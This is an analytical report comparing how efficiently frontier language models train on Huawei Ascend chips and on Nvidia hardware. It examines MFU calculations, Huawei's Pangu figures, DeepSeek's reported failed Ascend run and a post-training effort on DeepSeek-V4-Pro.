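# How efficiently frontier AI models train on Huawei Ascend and other Chinese chips

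## How training efficiency is measured, and the chips in question

Companies train large AI models on clusters of specialised chips, most of which come from the American firm Nvidia. US export controls keep Nvidia's fastest chips out of China, while the Chinese government urges companies to buy domestic ones. The leading domestic line is Ascend, from the electronics company Huawei, which calls its AI chips neural processing units (NPUs). In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

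A chip's data sheet gives its peak throughput, the most arithmetic it can do per second. Developers care about how much of that arithmetic goes into training the model, and the evidence for Ascend is mixed. Huawei reports using a respectable share of peak throughput to train its own Pangu models, but according to press reports, the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend and failed.

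### What the measure counts

The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a token is a word or a piece of one. MFU is the arithmetic the model requires per second, divided by what the chips could do at their peak:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak throughput per chip}}$$

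*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Nvidia, 2026) reports a benchmark in which Alibaba's model Qwen3-235B trained on 256 Nvidia H100 chips at 2,132 tokens per second per chip. Each token needed about 150 billion FLOP, so each chip delivered 320 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s). Blablová and Rahman list the H100's peak as 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which includes the common training format BF16. Dividing 320 by 989 gives an MFU of 32%.

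The usual estimate of training FLOP per token is six times the number of parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes twice as many, because it computes two gradients at every matrix, one for the inputs and one for the weights. Most large models today are mixtures of experts (MoE), which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, so their estimate counts only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters by Nvidia's count and activates 37 billion, so it needs about 222 billion FLOP per token. A dense model with 685 billion parameters, which uses all of them for every token, would need about 4.1 trillion.

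The rule leaves out most of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the text. Much of that arithmetic involves no parameters, and the amount grows with the length of the text. Qwen3-235B activates 22 billion parameters, so the rule gives 132 billion FLOP per token. Nvidia's throughput figures imply about 150 billion for sequences of 4,096 tokens and 739 billion for sequences of 131,072. At the longer length, the rule would leave out more than four fifths of the work.

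Some ways of counting parameters also leave out the output layer, which scores every entry in the vocabulary as a possible next token. *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts this layer at 14% of the arithmetic in a model with half a billion parameters and under 4% in one with 8 billion, so leaving it out matters mostly for small test models. For large runs on ordinary text lengths, the shortcut misses little of the arithmetic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an MoE model, includes the output layer but omits the attention arithmetic, which it puts at about 2% of the total.

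Those who include attention disagree on how much of it to count. A language model may use only earlier tokens, so masking removes half of the comparisons between tokens. He and colleagues count only the remaining half. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) counts attention in full, following the convention of Google's PaLM model, which adds 12 × layers × hidden size × sequence length to the six-times rule. The choice makes a large difference for a small model. He and colleagues' half-billion-parameter model ran at 41.7% on 16 H100s by their own method, but the same run would score 49.5% with attention in full and 33.8% with none. The gap is smaller for their 8-billion-parameter model, which scores 51.2% by their method, 54.5% with attention in full and 47.9% with none.

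The choice of peak can matter more. The H100 also computes in the 8-bit format FP8, at about twice its BF16 rate. Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 with FP8 on 1,024 H100s and got 368 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 37% of the BF16 peak or 19% of the FP8 peak. Neither peak is quite the right one to use, because FP8 training does some of its work in each format.

Recomputation can also inflate reported utilization. Training has to hold intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, these can exceed 130 GB per chip, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so developers discard some results and calculate them again. A run that repeats the entire forward pass does 8 FLOP per parameter instead of the 6 the model needs, and counting the repeated work raises an MFU of 30% to 40%. MFU by definition excludes this work, but a figure labeled only "utilization"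 may include it.

Even a carefully measured MFU covers only chips that are running. It leaves out downtime after a crash, the steps lost when a developer returns to the last saved state, and chips that sit in reserve or never join the run. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% for steady running on Nvidia's B300 chips and 18% averaged over all executed steps, both excluding downtime. The average is lower because every restart begins with a slow warm-up.

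### What Nvidia clusters reach

No chip gets near 100% of its peak throughput in training. When He and colleagues profiled their half-billion-parameter model on H100s, the large matrix multiplications took 56% of the computing time and ran at roughly 62% to 83% of peak. Attention took another 17% of the time and ran at 35% to 48% of peak. About a quarter of the time went on normalisation, activation functions and the optimizer, which add almost nothing to the FLOP count because the chip mostly waits for data from memory while running them.

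Dense models on Nvidia hardware therefore tend to reach between 40% and 50%. With Nvidia's standard training software, Megatron-LM, He and colleagues measured 42% to 49% for four dense models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and frameworks that an AI agent wrote for each model raised that to between 46% and 51%. These runs used only two to eight chips. On 16 chips, in a slightly different configuration, Megatron-LM reached 40.3% with the smallest model, down from 43.9% on two chips. A run on thousands of chips has far more communication to overlap with computation.

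MoE models train less efficiently than dense ones. A token's experts are often on different chips, so the token has to cross the network and come back in each MoE layer, and the experts' matrices are often too small to keep a chip busy. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication took up about 70% of the running time in Llama-3 405B, a dense model, and less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. Without optimisation, exchanging tokens between chips can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time.

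With every optimisation switched on, Nvidia reached 32% of the H100's BF16 peak for Qwen3-235B and 37% for DeepSeek-V3. On the newer GB200 system, DeepSeek-V3 reached 857 TFLOP/s in BF16. That is 38% of the 2,250 TFLOP/s that Blablová and Rahman list for the B200 chip, but the GB200 version is rated somewhat higher, so the true share is probably a few points lower. Nvidia also forced the model to spread its tokens evenly over the experts, which real training does not do. Less optimised runs reach lower shares. Beam got 21% on B300s, and He and colleagues got 23.5% for a 16-billion-parameter MoE model on eight H100s with Megatron-LM. A normal range for an MoE model on Nvidia chips is therefore roughly 20% to 37%. Huawei's Pangu results, 52% for a dense model and 30% for an MoE, should be compared with these Nvidia figures.

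### The Ascend chips

An Ascend chip divides its work between cube cores, which multiply matrices, and vector cores, which handle nearly everything else. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the Ascend 910B's throughput as 294.9 TFLOP/s for 16-bit matrix arithmetic and 9.2 TFLOP/s for 32-bit vector arithmetic. The two kinds of core also have separate working memories and exchange data through the shared cache and main memory, as *AMLA* (2025) describes for the later dual-die chip. Code that alternates between them loses time unless it schedules these transfers well.

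Huawei sold the 910B in several variants with different peak speeds. *MindVL* (2025) lists 400 TFLOP/s for the 910B1 and 376 for the 910B2. *AscSpMM* (2026) lists 313 for the 910B3, and Xue and colleagues' figure of 294.9 is for a version with 20 cube cores. A run that delivers 100 TFLOP/s per chip would have an MFU of 25% by the highest of these peaks and 34% by the lowest, so an MFU for "the 910B" means little without the peak used to calculate it.

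The 910C puts two dies in one package, so confusing per-die and per-chip figures causes a twofold error. Xue and colleagues give 378.9 TFLOP/s per die, or 758 per chip, while Blablová and Rahman give 752 per chip. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, give 300,000 TFLOP/s for a system of 384 chips, or 781 each. These figures can be checked against Huawei's own numbers. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, report that the system processes 6,688 prompt tokens per second per chip, with an efficiency of 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOP/s. Dividing the first number by the second implies a peak of 1,503 TFLOP/s for 8-bit integers. The 16-bit peak is usually half the 8-bit peak, which gives 752. They call the chip "Ascend 910", but *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) identifies it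 as the 910C. The chip has no native FP8, so it makes sense to measure its training efficiency against its BF16 peak.

It is less clear how much of this peak a program can reach. Blablová and Rahman cite DeepSeek tests in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, which they convert to 593 TFLOP/s, or about 80% of the 910C's peak. But they took 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, and the measurements they quote for an H100 are only 700 to 750 TFLOP/s on plain matrix multiplication. If DeepSeek compared measured speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 TFLOP/s, and any training run on it would be limited to less than 60% of its peak.

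Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 compensates for the weakness of the single chip by joining 384 of them, in 48 servers, through a network named Unified Bus. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% below bandwidth within one. This ought to suit MoE training. On H100s, Nvidia had to spread DeepSeek-V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, which its fast in-server links don't connect to each other, whereas in a CloudMatrix 384 all 64 chips would share the fast network. Patel and colleagues estimate that the system has almost double the BF16 throughput of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but draws 4.1 times the power.

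The newest series, the Ascend 950, also comes in many versions. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain that few dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute. The 950PR they tested had 28 cube cores and 128 GiB of memory. Because core counts vary so much between versions, a single peak throughput figure for the series would be misleading, as it is for the 910B.

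| | Year | BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Link speed (GB/s) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 900 | Blablová and Rahman |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 295–400, by variant | 64 | 392 | Xue and colleagues; *MindVL*; Blablová and Rahman |
| Ascend 910C, per chip | 2024 | 752–781 | 128 | 540 | Blablová and Rahman; Patel and colleagues |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | varies | 128 (one variant) | – | Shan and Patel |
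| CloudMatrix 384 | 2025 | 289,000–300,000 | about 49,000 | 540 or less per chip | Patel and colleagues; products of the 910C row |

The link speeds are the least reliable figures in the table. *MindVL* lists only a 64 GB/s PCIe connection for the 910B. Blablová and Rahman write that Unified Bus has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink, but their own figures of 540 and 900 GB/s put it at 60%. They also list 32 GB of memory for the 910B, while *MindVL* and Xue and colleagues both list 64 GB.

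### The same model on both kinds of chip

Experiments that train the same model on different chips are more informative than comparisons of different models on different clusters, where much besides the chip affects efficiency. *HAPMoE* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trained two MoE models, the larger with about 122 billion parameters, on 16 Nvidia H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) and on 16 Ascend 910Bs. It plots MFU without printing the values, so we can't calculate the exact ratio between the two chips' MFU. When its planner had to divide the model evenly among the chips, a training step took 12% longer on the H800s and 18% longer on the 910Bs.

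He and colleagues give figures for a much smaller dense model, MiniCPM5-1B. It ran at 48.5% on two H100s with Megatron-LM, and at 40.2% on two Ascend 910s with MindSpeed, Huawei's counterpart to Megatron-LM. The AI-written frameworks raised these to 50.8% and 46.4%, narrowing the gap from about eight points to about four, which suggests that much of Ascend's shortfall lay in the software. The Ascend baseline is uncertain, however, because He and colleagues had not verified that MindSpeed's log counts FLOP the same way they do.

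Similar percentages of peak can mean very different speeds. He and colleagues don't name the Ascend variant they used or give its peak, but their custom matrix code assumes 20 cube cores, which fits the 910B that Xue and colleagues describe. If they used the 910B, 40.2% of its peak is 119 TFLOP/s, while 48.5% of an H100's peak is 480 TFLOP/s, about four times as much. The Ascend percentages were lower in a longer run on 32 devices, at 33.6% with MindSpeed and 37.0% with an earlier AI-written framework.

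## Huawei's Pangu models: 52% for a dense model, 30% for a mixture of experts

Huawei reports a higher share of peak throughput for its own large dense model than He and colleagues measured in these small runs. Its Pangu team published the two main figures in spring 2025, 52% for a dense model and 30% for a mixture-of-experts model, and explained in some detail how it reached them. It did not publish the peak throughput used to calculate either percentage, so anyone checking them has to assume a value.

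### The dense model

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters and 94 layers, which Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. The paper does not name the chip variant, but the servers held eight chips each, with 64 GB of memory per chip, which is consistent with the 910B.

The eight chips in a server split every large matrix among them. Eight servers form a pipeline, each holding an eighth of the layers and passing its results to the next. These 64 chips hold one copy of the model, and 128 copies process different text at the same time.

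A pipeline leaves chips idle in every training step. Each copy cuts its share of the batch into micro-batches and feeds them in one after another, so the last server has nothing to do until the first micro-batch has passed through the other seven. Similar gaps open up as the backward pass returns through the chain. With p stages and n micro-batches, the idle share, called the pipeline bubble, is

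$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+n}$$

For most of the run, a batch held 2,048 sequences, or 16 for each copy of the model. If each micro-batch is one sequence, 8 stages and 16 micro-batches give an idle share of 7/(7 + 16), or 30.4%, close to the paper's 30.45%. To shrink the bubble, the team gave each server six short slices of the model from different depths instead of one long slice. The first micro-batch then reaches the last server after a sixth of the earlier wait, so the idle share falls to 7/(7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%, which matches the paper. This increases traffic between servers, because every micro-batch now travels along the chain six times.

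Raising the busy share from 70% to 93% increases throughput by about a third. The gain was larger early on, before the batch reached 2,048 sequences at 1.9 trillion tokens. The run started with a batch of 1,024 sequences, or 8 micro-batches for each copy. At that size, the same formulas give a bubble of 47% without the slices and 13% with them, so the slices increase throughput by more than 60%.

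The smaller bubble and a careful division of layers among the stages brought MFU to about 43%. The team then worked on reducing the time that chips lose within each layer. Because eight chips share each matrix, they have to exchange data before and after multiplying, and normally the multiplication can't start until all the data has arrived. The team's fused operation, MC2, splits both the exchange and the multiplication into small pieces, so that a chip can multiply one piece while the next is arriving. Another fused operation computes attention without first building the full table of which tokens may be compared with which. Others merge small steps such as normalisation, so that chips access memory less often.

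Together these changes raised MFU from 43% to 52%, a gain of 9 percentage points, or about 21% in relative terms. The paper mislabels this as a "9% relative improvement". The team does not break the gain down by technique, so the contribution of MC2 alone is unknown.

The paper's account of the training system doesn't give the run's length, but it can be estimated from the model's size and training data. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens takes 1.07×10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip peaks at 320 TFLOP/s, within the 910B's range of 295 to 400, then 8,192 chips at 52% utilization deliver 1.36×10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The run would take about 91 days, plus any downtime.

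An MFU of 52% is slightly above the 40% to 50% that is usual for dense models on Nvidia chips, but it isn't implausible. A slower chip needs less data per second to stay busy, and a 135-billion-parameter model has much larger matrices than the one-billion-parameter model that reached 37% on 32 Ascend devices. The figure also depends slightly on how the arithmetic is counted. Counting attention in full adds 7% at 4,096 tokens, so if the 52% includes it, the figure would be 49% without it. The team didn't publish this model's training speed in tokens per second, so outsiders can't recompute the figure.

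### Fitting a mixture of experts to the chip

In May 2025 the team published *Pangu Ultra MoE*, which describes a model with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. Training reached an MFU of 30.0% on about 6,000 chips.

The mixture of experts has the lower figure because of several difficulties that a dense model doesn't have. Much of the traffic between experts crosses the slow links between servers. The load is also uneven, because the router sends each token to eight of 256 experts but picks some more often than others, and every chip has to wait for the busiest one. Memory is short as well, because each chip holds its part of a far larger model along with copies of the tokens its experts receive.

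One common remedy for uneven load is to cap the number of tokens per expert and let the rest skip the layer. When the team tested a cap of 1.5 times the average load, a 20-billion-parameter model skipped about 6% of its token assignments and learned measurably worse. The 718-billion-parameter model would have skipped about 8%. The team therefore kept every token and dealt with the imbalance in software. Nvidia forced an even spread in its benchmarks, so its 32% to 37% doesn't reflect the efficiency lost to uneven load, as Huawei's 30% does.

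The team chose the model's shape to suit the chip. It wrote a simulator that estimates how long the 910B takes for each calculation, memory access and transfer, and used it to compare about 10,000 configurations. The configuration it chose has 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,680, meaning that 7,680 numbers represent each token between layers. A wide model does more arithmetic for each byte it moves, which helps on a chip whose arithmetic is fast relative to its bandwidth. The team also kept the matrix dimensions to multiples of 256 because the chip's cube cores multiply blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, and these dimensions still divide evenly into such blocks after a matrix is split across several chips.

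The number of layers has to fit the pipeline. The team used 16 stages with two slices each and two layers per slice, which gives 64 places. The 61 ordinary layers, an extra prediction layer and the output stage fit into these, but 66 layers would not. That probably explains much of why a 66-layer version of the same model trained nearly 15% more slowly in simulation. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2 on the real cluster, but an error of this size matters less for ranking designs.

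### How the team got from 18.9% to 30.0%

The software changes mostly keep data off the slow links between servers or transfer it while the chips are computing. Each layer's experts are spread across 32 chips in four servers. In the usual exchange, a chip sends a separate copy of each token to each of the token's eight experts, and most copies cross between servers. The team split this exchange into two stages. Each token first goes once to each of the other three servers, and the chips within each server then pass it to the right experts over their fast links. By the paper's formulas, this cuts traffic between servers from eight copies per token to three.

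The chips hide the remaining traffic by running the forward pass of one micro-batch together with the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other communicates. In the backward pass, they compute the gradient for the inputs first, since the preceding layer's gradients depend on it, and compute the gradient for the weights later, when they would otherwise be idle. The team reports that 95% of communication overlaps with computation.

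To save memory without recomputing whole layers, the Pangu team recomputed only results that are large but quick to calculate, such as the keys and values in attention and the rearranged copies of tokens. It moved some other results to the server's main memory and fetched them back shortly before the backward pass needed them.

For the uneven load, a planner predicts each expert's traffic from recent steps and moves experts between chips, with their weights and optimizer data, whenever a layer becomes too lopsided. For models with many small experts, the team puts the reduction in imbalance between chips at 80% to 90%, and the gain in MFU at 10% in relative terms. Its list of cumulative gains has no separate entry for this:

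| Change | Cumulative gain in MFU | Resulting MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recomputation and swapping to main memory | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Overlap of communication and computation | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Less waiting for the server's CPU | 49.2% | 28.2% |
| Fused operations | 58.7% | 30.0% |

The middle values in the last column are 18.9% multiplied by the gains. The largest single improvement, about four percentage points, came from changing how the CPUs issue instructions to the chips. In an MoE layer, the CPU needs the number of tokens going to each expert before it can issue the next instructions, and the chip can run out of work during this wait. Among other changes, the team reordered the instructions so that a long matrix multiplication keeps the chip busy in the meantime. Software gains like this suggest that much of the baseline's low efficiency was not due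 to hardware limits.

### Checking the 30%

For this model the team did publish a speed, 1.46 million tokens per second. At 17.2 seconds per step, that is about 25 million tokens per step. Dividing each stage into two slices cut the bubble from 18.98% to 10.49%, which by the formula above means 64 micro-batches for each copy of the model, with two sequences in each. A copy takes 128 chips, so if "6K" means 6,144 chips, there are 48 copies and 6,144 sequences per step. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, that is 25.2 million tokens, which matches the total from the published speed, so the sequences were probably 4,096 tokens long.

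The reported 30% MFU is harder to reproduce. Six times 39 billion parameters is 234 billion FLOP per token, so 1.46 million tokens per second on 6,144 chips comes to 56 TFLOP/s per chip, or about 17% of the 320 TFLOP/s assumed above.

Attention accounts for part of the gap. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, follows PaLM's convention of counting attention in full, but uses heads × head size instead of the hidden size. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports 128 heads but not their size. If they have the same dimensions as those in DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same attention mechanism, attention adds about 61 billion FLOP per token when counted in full, or half that when counted only for earlier tokens.

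The extra prediction layer, which trains the model to predict one more token ahead, adds less. The team says this layer and the output stage together take 2.5 times as long to run as an ordinary layer. Even if the 39 billion parameters include none of this, it adds about 4% more work, or 10 billion FLOP per token. That brings the total to about 305 billion FLOP per token and the estimated MFU to 23%, or 20% if only half the attention computation is counted.

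The remaining gap depends on the peak throughput assumed for each chip. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), the team's paper on a smaller model, gives 256 TFLOP/s for each chip in its Ascend 800T A2 servers. With that peak, the estimate reaches 28%, close to the published 30%. But 256 TFLOP/s is an odd figure because it matches what Huawei announced in 2019 for the original Ascend 910, and the team may have copied an old specification. The table shows how much the choice of peak changes the estimate.

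| Assumed peak (TFLOP/s) | Pangu Ultra MoE, parameters only | With full attention and extra layer | Length of the Pangu Ultra run at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22% | 28% | 113 days |
| 295 | 19% | 25% | 98 days |
| 320 | 17% | 23% | 91 days |
| 400 | 14% | 18% | 73 days |

The team may instead have counted recomputed work, but a low peak seems more likely, though the published numbers aren't enough to be sure. Adding a full second forward pass to the 305 billion FLOP would give almost exactly the published 30% at a peak of 320 TFLOP/s. But MFU by definition excludes recomputed work, and the optimised run repeated only parts of the forward pass. The baseline run processed 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips, and its 18.9% MFU implies the same FLOP per token as the optimised run's 30.0%, although the two runs recomputed different amounts.

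If Huawei divided by 256 TFLOP/s when its chips could do 320, the dense model's 52% would also fall to 42%. Both models' results would still be respectable, but speed is a safer basis than the percentage for estimating how much training China's chips can do. Even counting attention in full, Pangu Ultra MoE got about 73 TFLOP/s out of each chip, while Nvidia got 368 out of an H100 with DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar size and design. FP8 and evenly spread tokens helped Nvidia, but the fivefold difference in speed is much larger than the difference between 30% and 37%.

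Huawei also has an interest in these numbers, since it sells the chips and presents both papers as proof that Ascend can train large models. The reported bubbles, batch sizes and step times are consistent with each other, so the team probably didn't invent the runs. That consistency doesn't show that 30% was the average over months of training, and the paper's own baseline suggests that the software improved along the way. In October 2025 Huawei released the weights of an updated version, announced in *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025). Outsiders can use the weights to check the parameter count, but not the training speed.

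### The 41% claim

At the end of May 2025, Zhao (2025) reported in *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, that Huawei had raised pre-training MFU from 30% to 41% in less than a month on a cluster of about 10,000 chips. Zhao attributes the increase to better overlap, less waiting for CPUs, improved memory management and a more even division of attention work.

Neither of the team's two MoE papers supports the 41% claim with a measurement. The highest MFU reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* is 30.0%. *Pangu Pro MoE* says further work had raised the larger model's MFU, but gives no number and promises details soon. It reports a 35% relative gain from similar changes on its own smaller model, also without an absolute figure. The same relative gain on 30% would give 40.5%, so 41% is plausible, but it remains a press figure with no published chip count, speed or peak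 behind it. Taken at face value, it would beat Nvidia's own best result for DeepSeek-V3 on the H100. If Huawei kept its earlier way of counting, 41% corresponds to about 31% of a 320 TFLOP/s peak with attention counted in full.

The 41% figure can't be from the training of Pangu Ultra MoE, because the May paper already contains test results for the finished model. Zhao mentions more than "18TB" of training data. If that means 18 trillion tokens, the run would have taken 143 days even at the speed that gave the 30% figure.

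Huawei has since moved on to a smaller MoE with 505 billion parameters, openPangu-2.0-Pro. The company says it did all of the pre-training on the 910B, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei and Zhejiang University, reports running an MoE of the same size at 421,000 tokens per second on 384 of the newer dual-die cards. In a separate test on 128 dies, the paper's software cut the time per step by 25.5% compared with a Megatron setup. Huawei's engineers were therefore still finding large savings in software more than a year after the Pangu papers. Those savings, and the 34% MFU for post-training DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend, make an MFU above 30% look attainable.

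### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion parameters, 16.5 billion of them active, and the team reports training it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 chips. The model avoids most of the load imbalance between chips by dividing its experts into eight groups and using one expert from each group for every token. If each chip holds one group, all chips get the same number of tokens.

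In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub concluding that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, instead of training it from scratch. The group compared how widely the attention weights vary from layer to layer in the two models and found a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, said that it had not made the model by further training another company's model, and that its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used.

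*Pangu Pro MoE* lists 48 layers, a hidden size of 5,120, 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads for its model, all the same as in Qwen2.5-14B. Matching dimensions would make it easy to reuse attention weights, but developers often copy a successful layout without copying the weights.

The dispute has little bearing on the efficiency figures. A training step needs the same arithmetic whether the weights start out random or come from another model, so MFU would be the same. The accusation also concerned the only one of the three Pangu models for which Huawei gave no absolute MFU. If the accusation were true, it would undermine Huawei's claim that it trained this model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, and so weaken the evidence that Ascend clusters can sustain long runs. It would also be a reason to trust the team's other reports less.

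Huawei presented the Pangu models as rivals to DeepSeek-R1 in its 2025 papers. But in 2026 Richard Yu, the executive who had taken over their development, called their underperformance unacceptable, according to Digitimes.

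## Training on Ascend outside Huawei: DeepSeek, Zhipu, China Telecom and a Shenzhen institute

Huawei trained Pangu with engineers who know the chips and can change the underlying software. Training runs by other developers are better evidence of what China's AI industry can do with Ascend, although Huawei staff helped with most of the runs described here.

### DeepSeek's failed run and its later plans

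The claim that DeepSeek failed to train a model on Ascend comes from an August 2025 Financial Times article, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), which cited three people familiar with the matter. They said Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after it released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek then ran into "persistent technical issues" while training the successor, R2, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Huawei's for inference (running a finished model). These issues were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch, according to SemiWiki's summary of the article, *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run.

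These accounts leave out what went wrong, which Ascend chip DeepSeek used, how many it had and how far the training got. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* also cites industry sources who found that Chinese chips in general lag behind Nvidia's in stability, connectivity and software.

Later retellings merged the two. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* presents unstable performance, slow links between chips and Huawei's CANN software as problems DeepSeek itself had. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, describes months of failed attempts, and TweakTown's *Huawei pressure blamed for DeepSeek's next-gen AI model delay* identifies the chip as the 910C. All of this may be true, but the three sources aren't reported to have said it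 about the failed run.

In June 2025 The Information had already attributed R2's delay to a shortage of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with the model's performance, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025). This is compatible with the Financial Times's account, since a failure on Ascend would have made DeepSeek need more Nvidia chips. If the Financial Times is right, a very capable team that was new to Ascend couldn't switch to it within a few months. Huawei was training large models on Ascend at about the same time, so DeepSeek's failure doesn't mean the chips can't be used for that.

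DeepSeek's next large model, V4, was probably trained on Nvidia chips too, but the evidence is thin. An anonymous senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Reuters couldn't find out how the official got the information.

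DeepSeek has nevertheless been preparing for domestic chips. In August 2025 it said that its V3.1 model used a variant of the FP8 number format designed for Chinese chips due out soon. It has since adapted some of its software infrastructure to domestic processors. In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend. TechNode's English summary, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), adds that Ascend has so far mainly run DeepSeek's finished models. The summary gives no chip version, cluster size or date. DeepSeek also once planned to train R2 on Ascend, so the V5 report is evidence of little beyond the company's intentions.

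### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Shenzhen

Another group has already trained a DeepSeek model on Ascend, but only in post-training, the shorter stage that adapts a finished model. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other Shenzhen research bodies worked with Huawei to update all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They wanted to make it better at operations research, in which it has to turn a description of a scheduling or transport problem into equations and code for a solver.

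*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimisation raised the MFU of this training from 11.67% with publicly available settings to 34.22%. The training ran on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses Ascend 910C chips.

A profile of one training step shows where the time went. Communication took up 52.2% of the time that the devices spent running operations:

| Type of communication | Time in the profile | Share of communication |
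|---|---|---|
| Combining partial results, and exchanging weights and gradients | 19.7 s | 48% |
| Passing results between pipeline stages | 15.0 s | 37% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 5.9 s | 15% |

The largest item comes from a lack of memory. Each processor, as the team counts them, has 64 GB, which corresponds to one of the 910C's two dies. To fit the model, a simple setup has to split each layer's matrices among four processors, which then exchange their partial results.

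Much of the second item is pipeline idle time, which the profile counts as communication. Traffic between experts, which can dominate training time on H100 clusters, takes little time here because the CloudMatrix network is fast.

The team therefore concentrated on the first two items. It split the attention matrices between two processors instead of four and left each expert whole. It also gave each of the eight pipeline stages several short slices of the model, as Huawei had done for Pangu Ultra. It rejected DualPipeV, a schedule that hides expert traffic behind computation, because it would have sped up only the smallest item and used far more memory. The processors were already using 52 to 55 GB of their 64 GB of memory.

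The team also freed memory on the chips by moving the optimizer's data to the servers' main memory, fetching each piece while the chip was still updating the previous one. To fill idle time, the team used the wait before the token exchange to run the one expert in each layer that processes every token. That expert can start before the chip knows where tokens will be sent.

### Why sparse attention runs badly on the chip

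DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only selected parts of the earlier context. This reduces arithmetic, but the chip has to collect the selected data from scattered places in memory. Ascend's cube cores multiply large, regular blocks quickly, but sit idle while the chip works out addresses and moves small pieces of data.

The backward pass of sparse attention took 16.9% of computing time in the profile, more than any other operation. All sparse-attention operations together took about a quarter, more than ordinary and expert matrix multiplication combined. During the backward pass, the vector cores spent only 9.5% of the time calculating.

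Part of this was due to wasteful code. The earlier material that neighbouring tokens select overlaps by about 99.8%, but the original program fetched it again for every token. The team built an AI agent, AuraKernel, which rewrote the program to process neighbouring tokens together. The backward pass then ran 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast, but sparse attention still takes a lot of time.

The chip also lost time on very small operations. One training step contained 206,503 of them, and 58% finished in under 20 microseconds. Many only copied data or converted numbers between formats. Merging chains of these operations made individual parts of the model 1.9 to 8.9 times as fast.

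The merged operations and faster attention affected only a small share of the step. Based on the published timings, they save roughly 8 of the 78 seconds in the profile, so most of the near-tripling in MFU probably came from dividing the model better and reducing idle time.

An MFU of 34% is slightly above the 30% that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE and within Nvidia's range for such models. If the team divided by a peak of 752 TFLOP/s per 910C, each chip delivered about 257 TFLOP/s, which would be 70% of what Nvidia got from an H100 with DeepSeek-V3. But the main text omits the peak, the number of tokens per second and how the team counted the arithmetic in sparse attention, so readers can't check the percentage as they can Pangu's.

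### What post-training leaves untested

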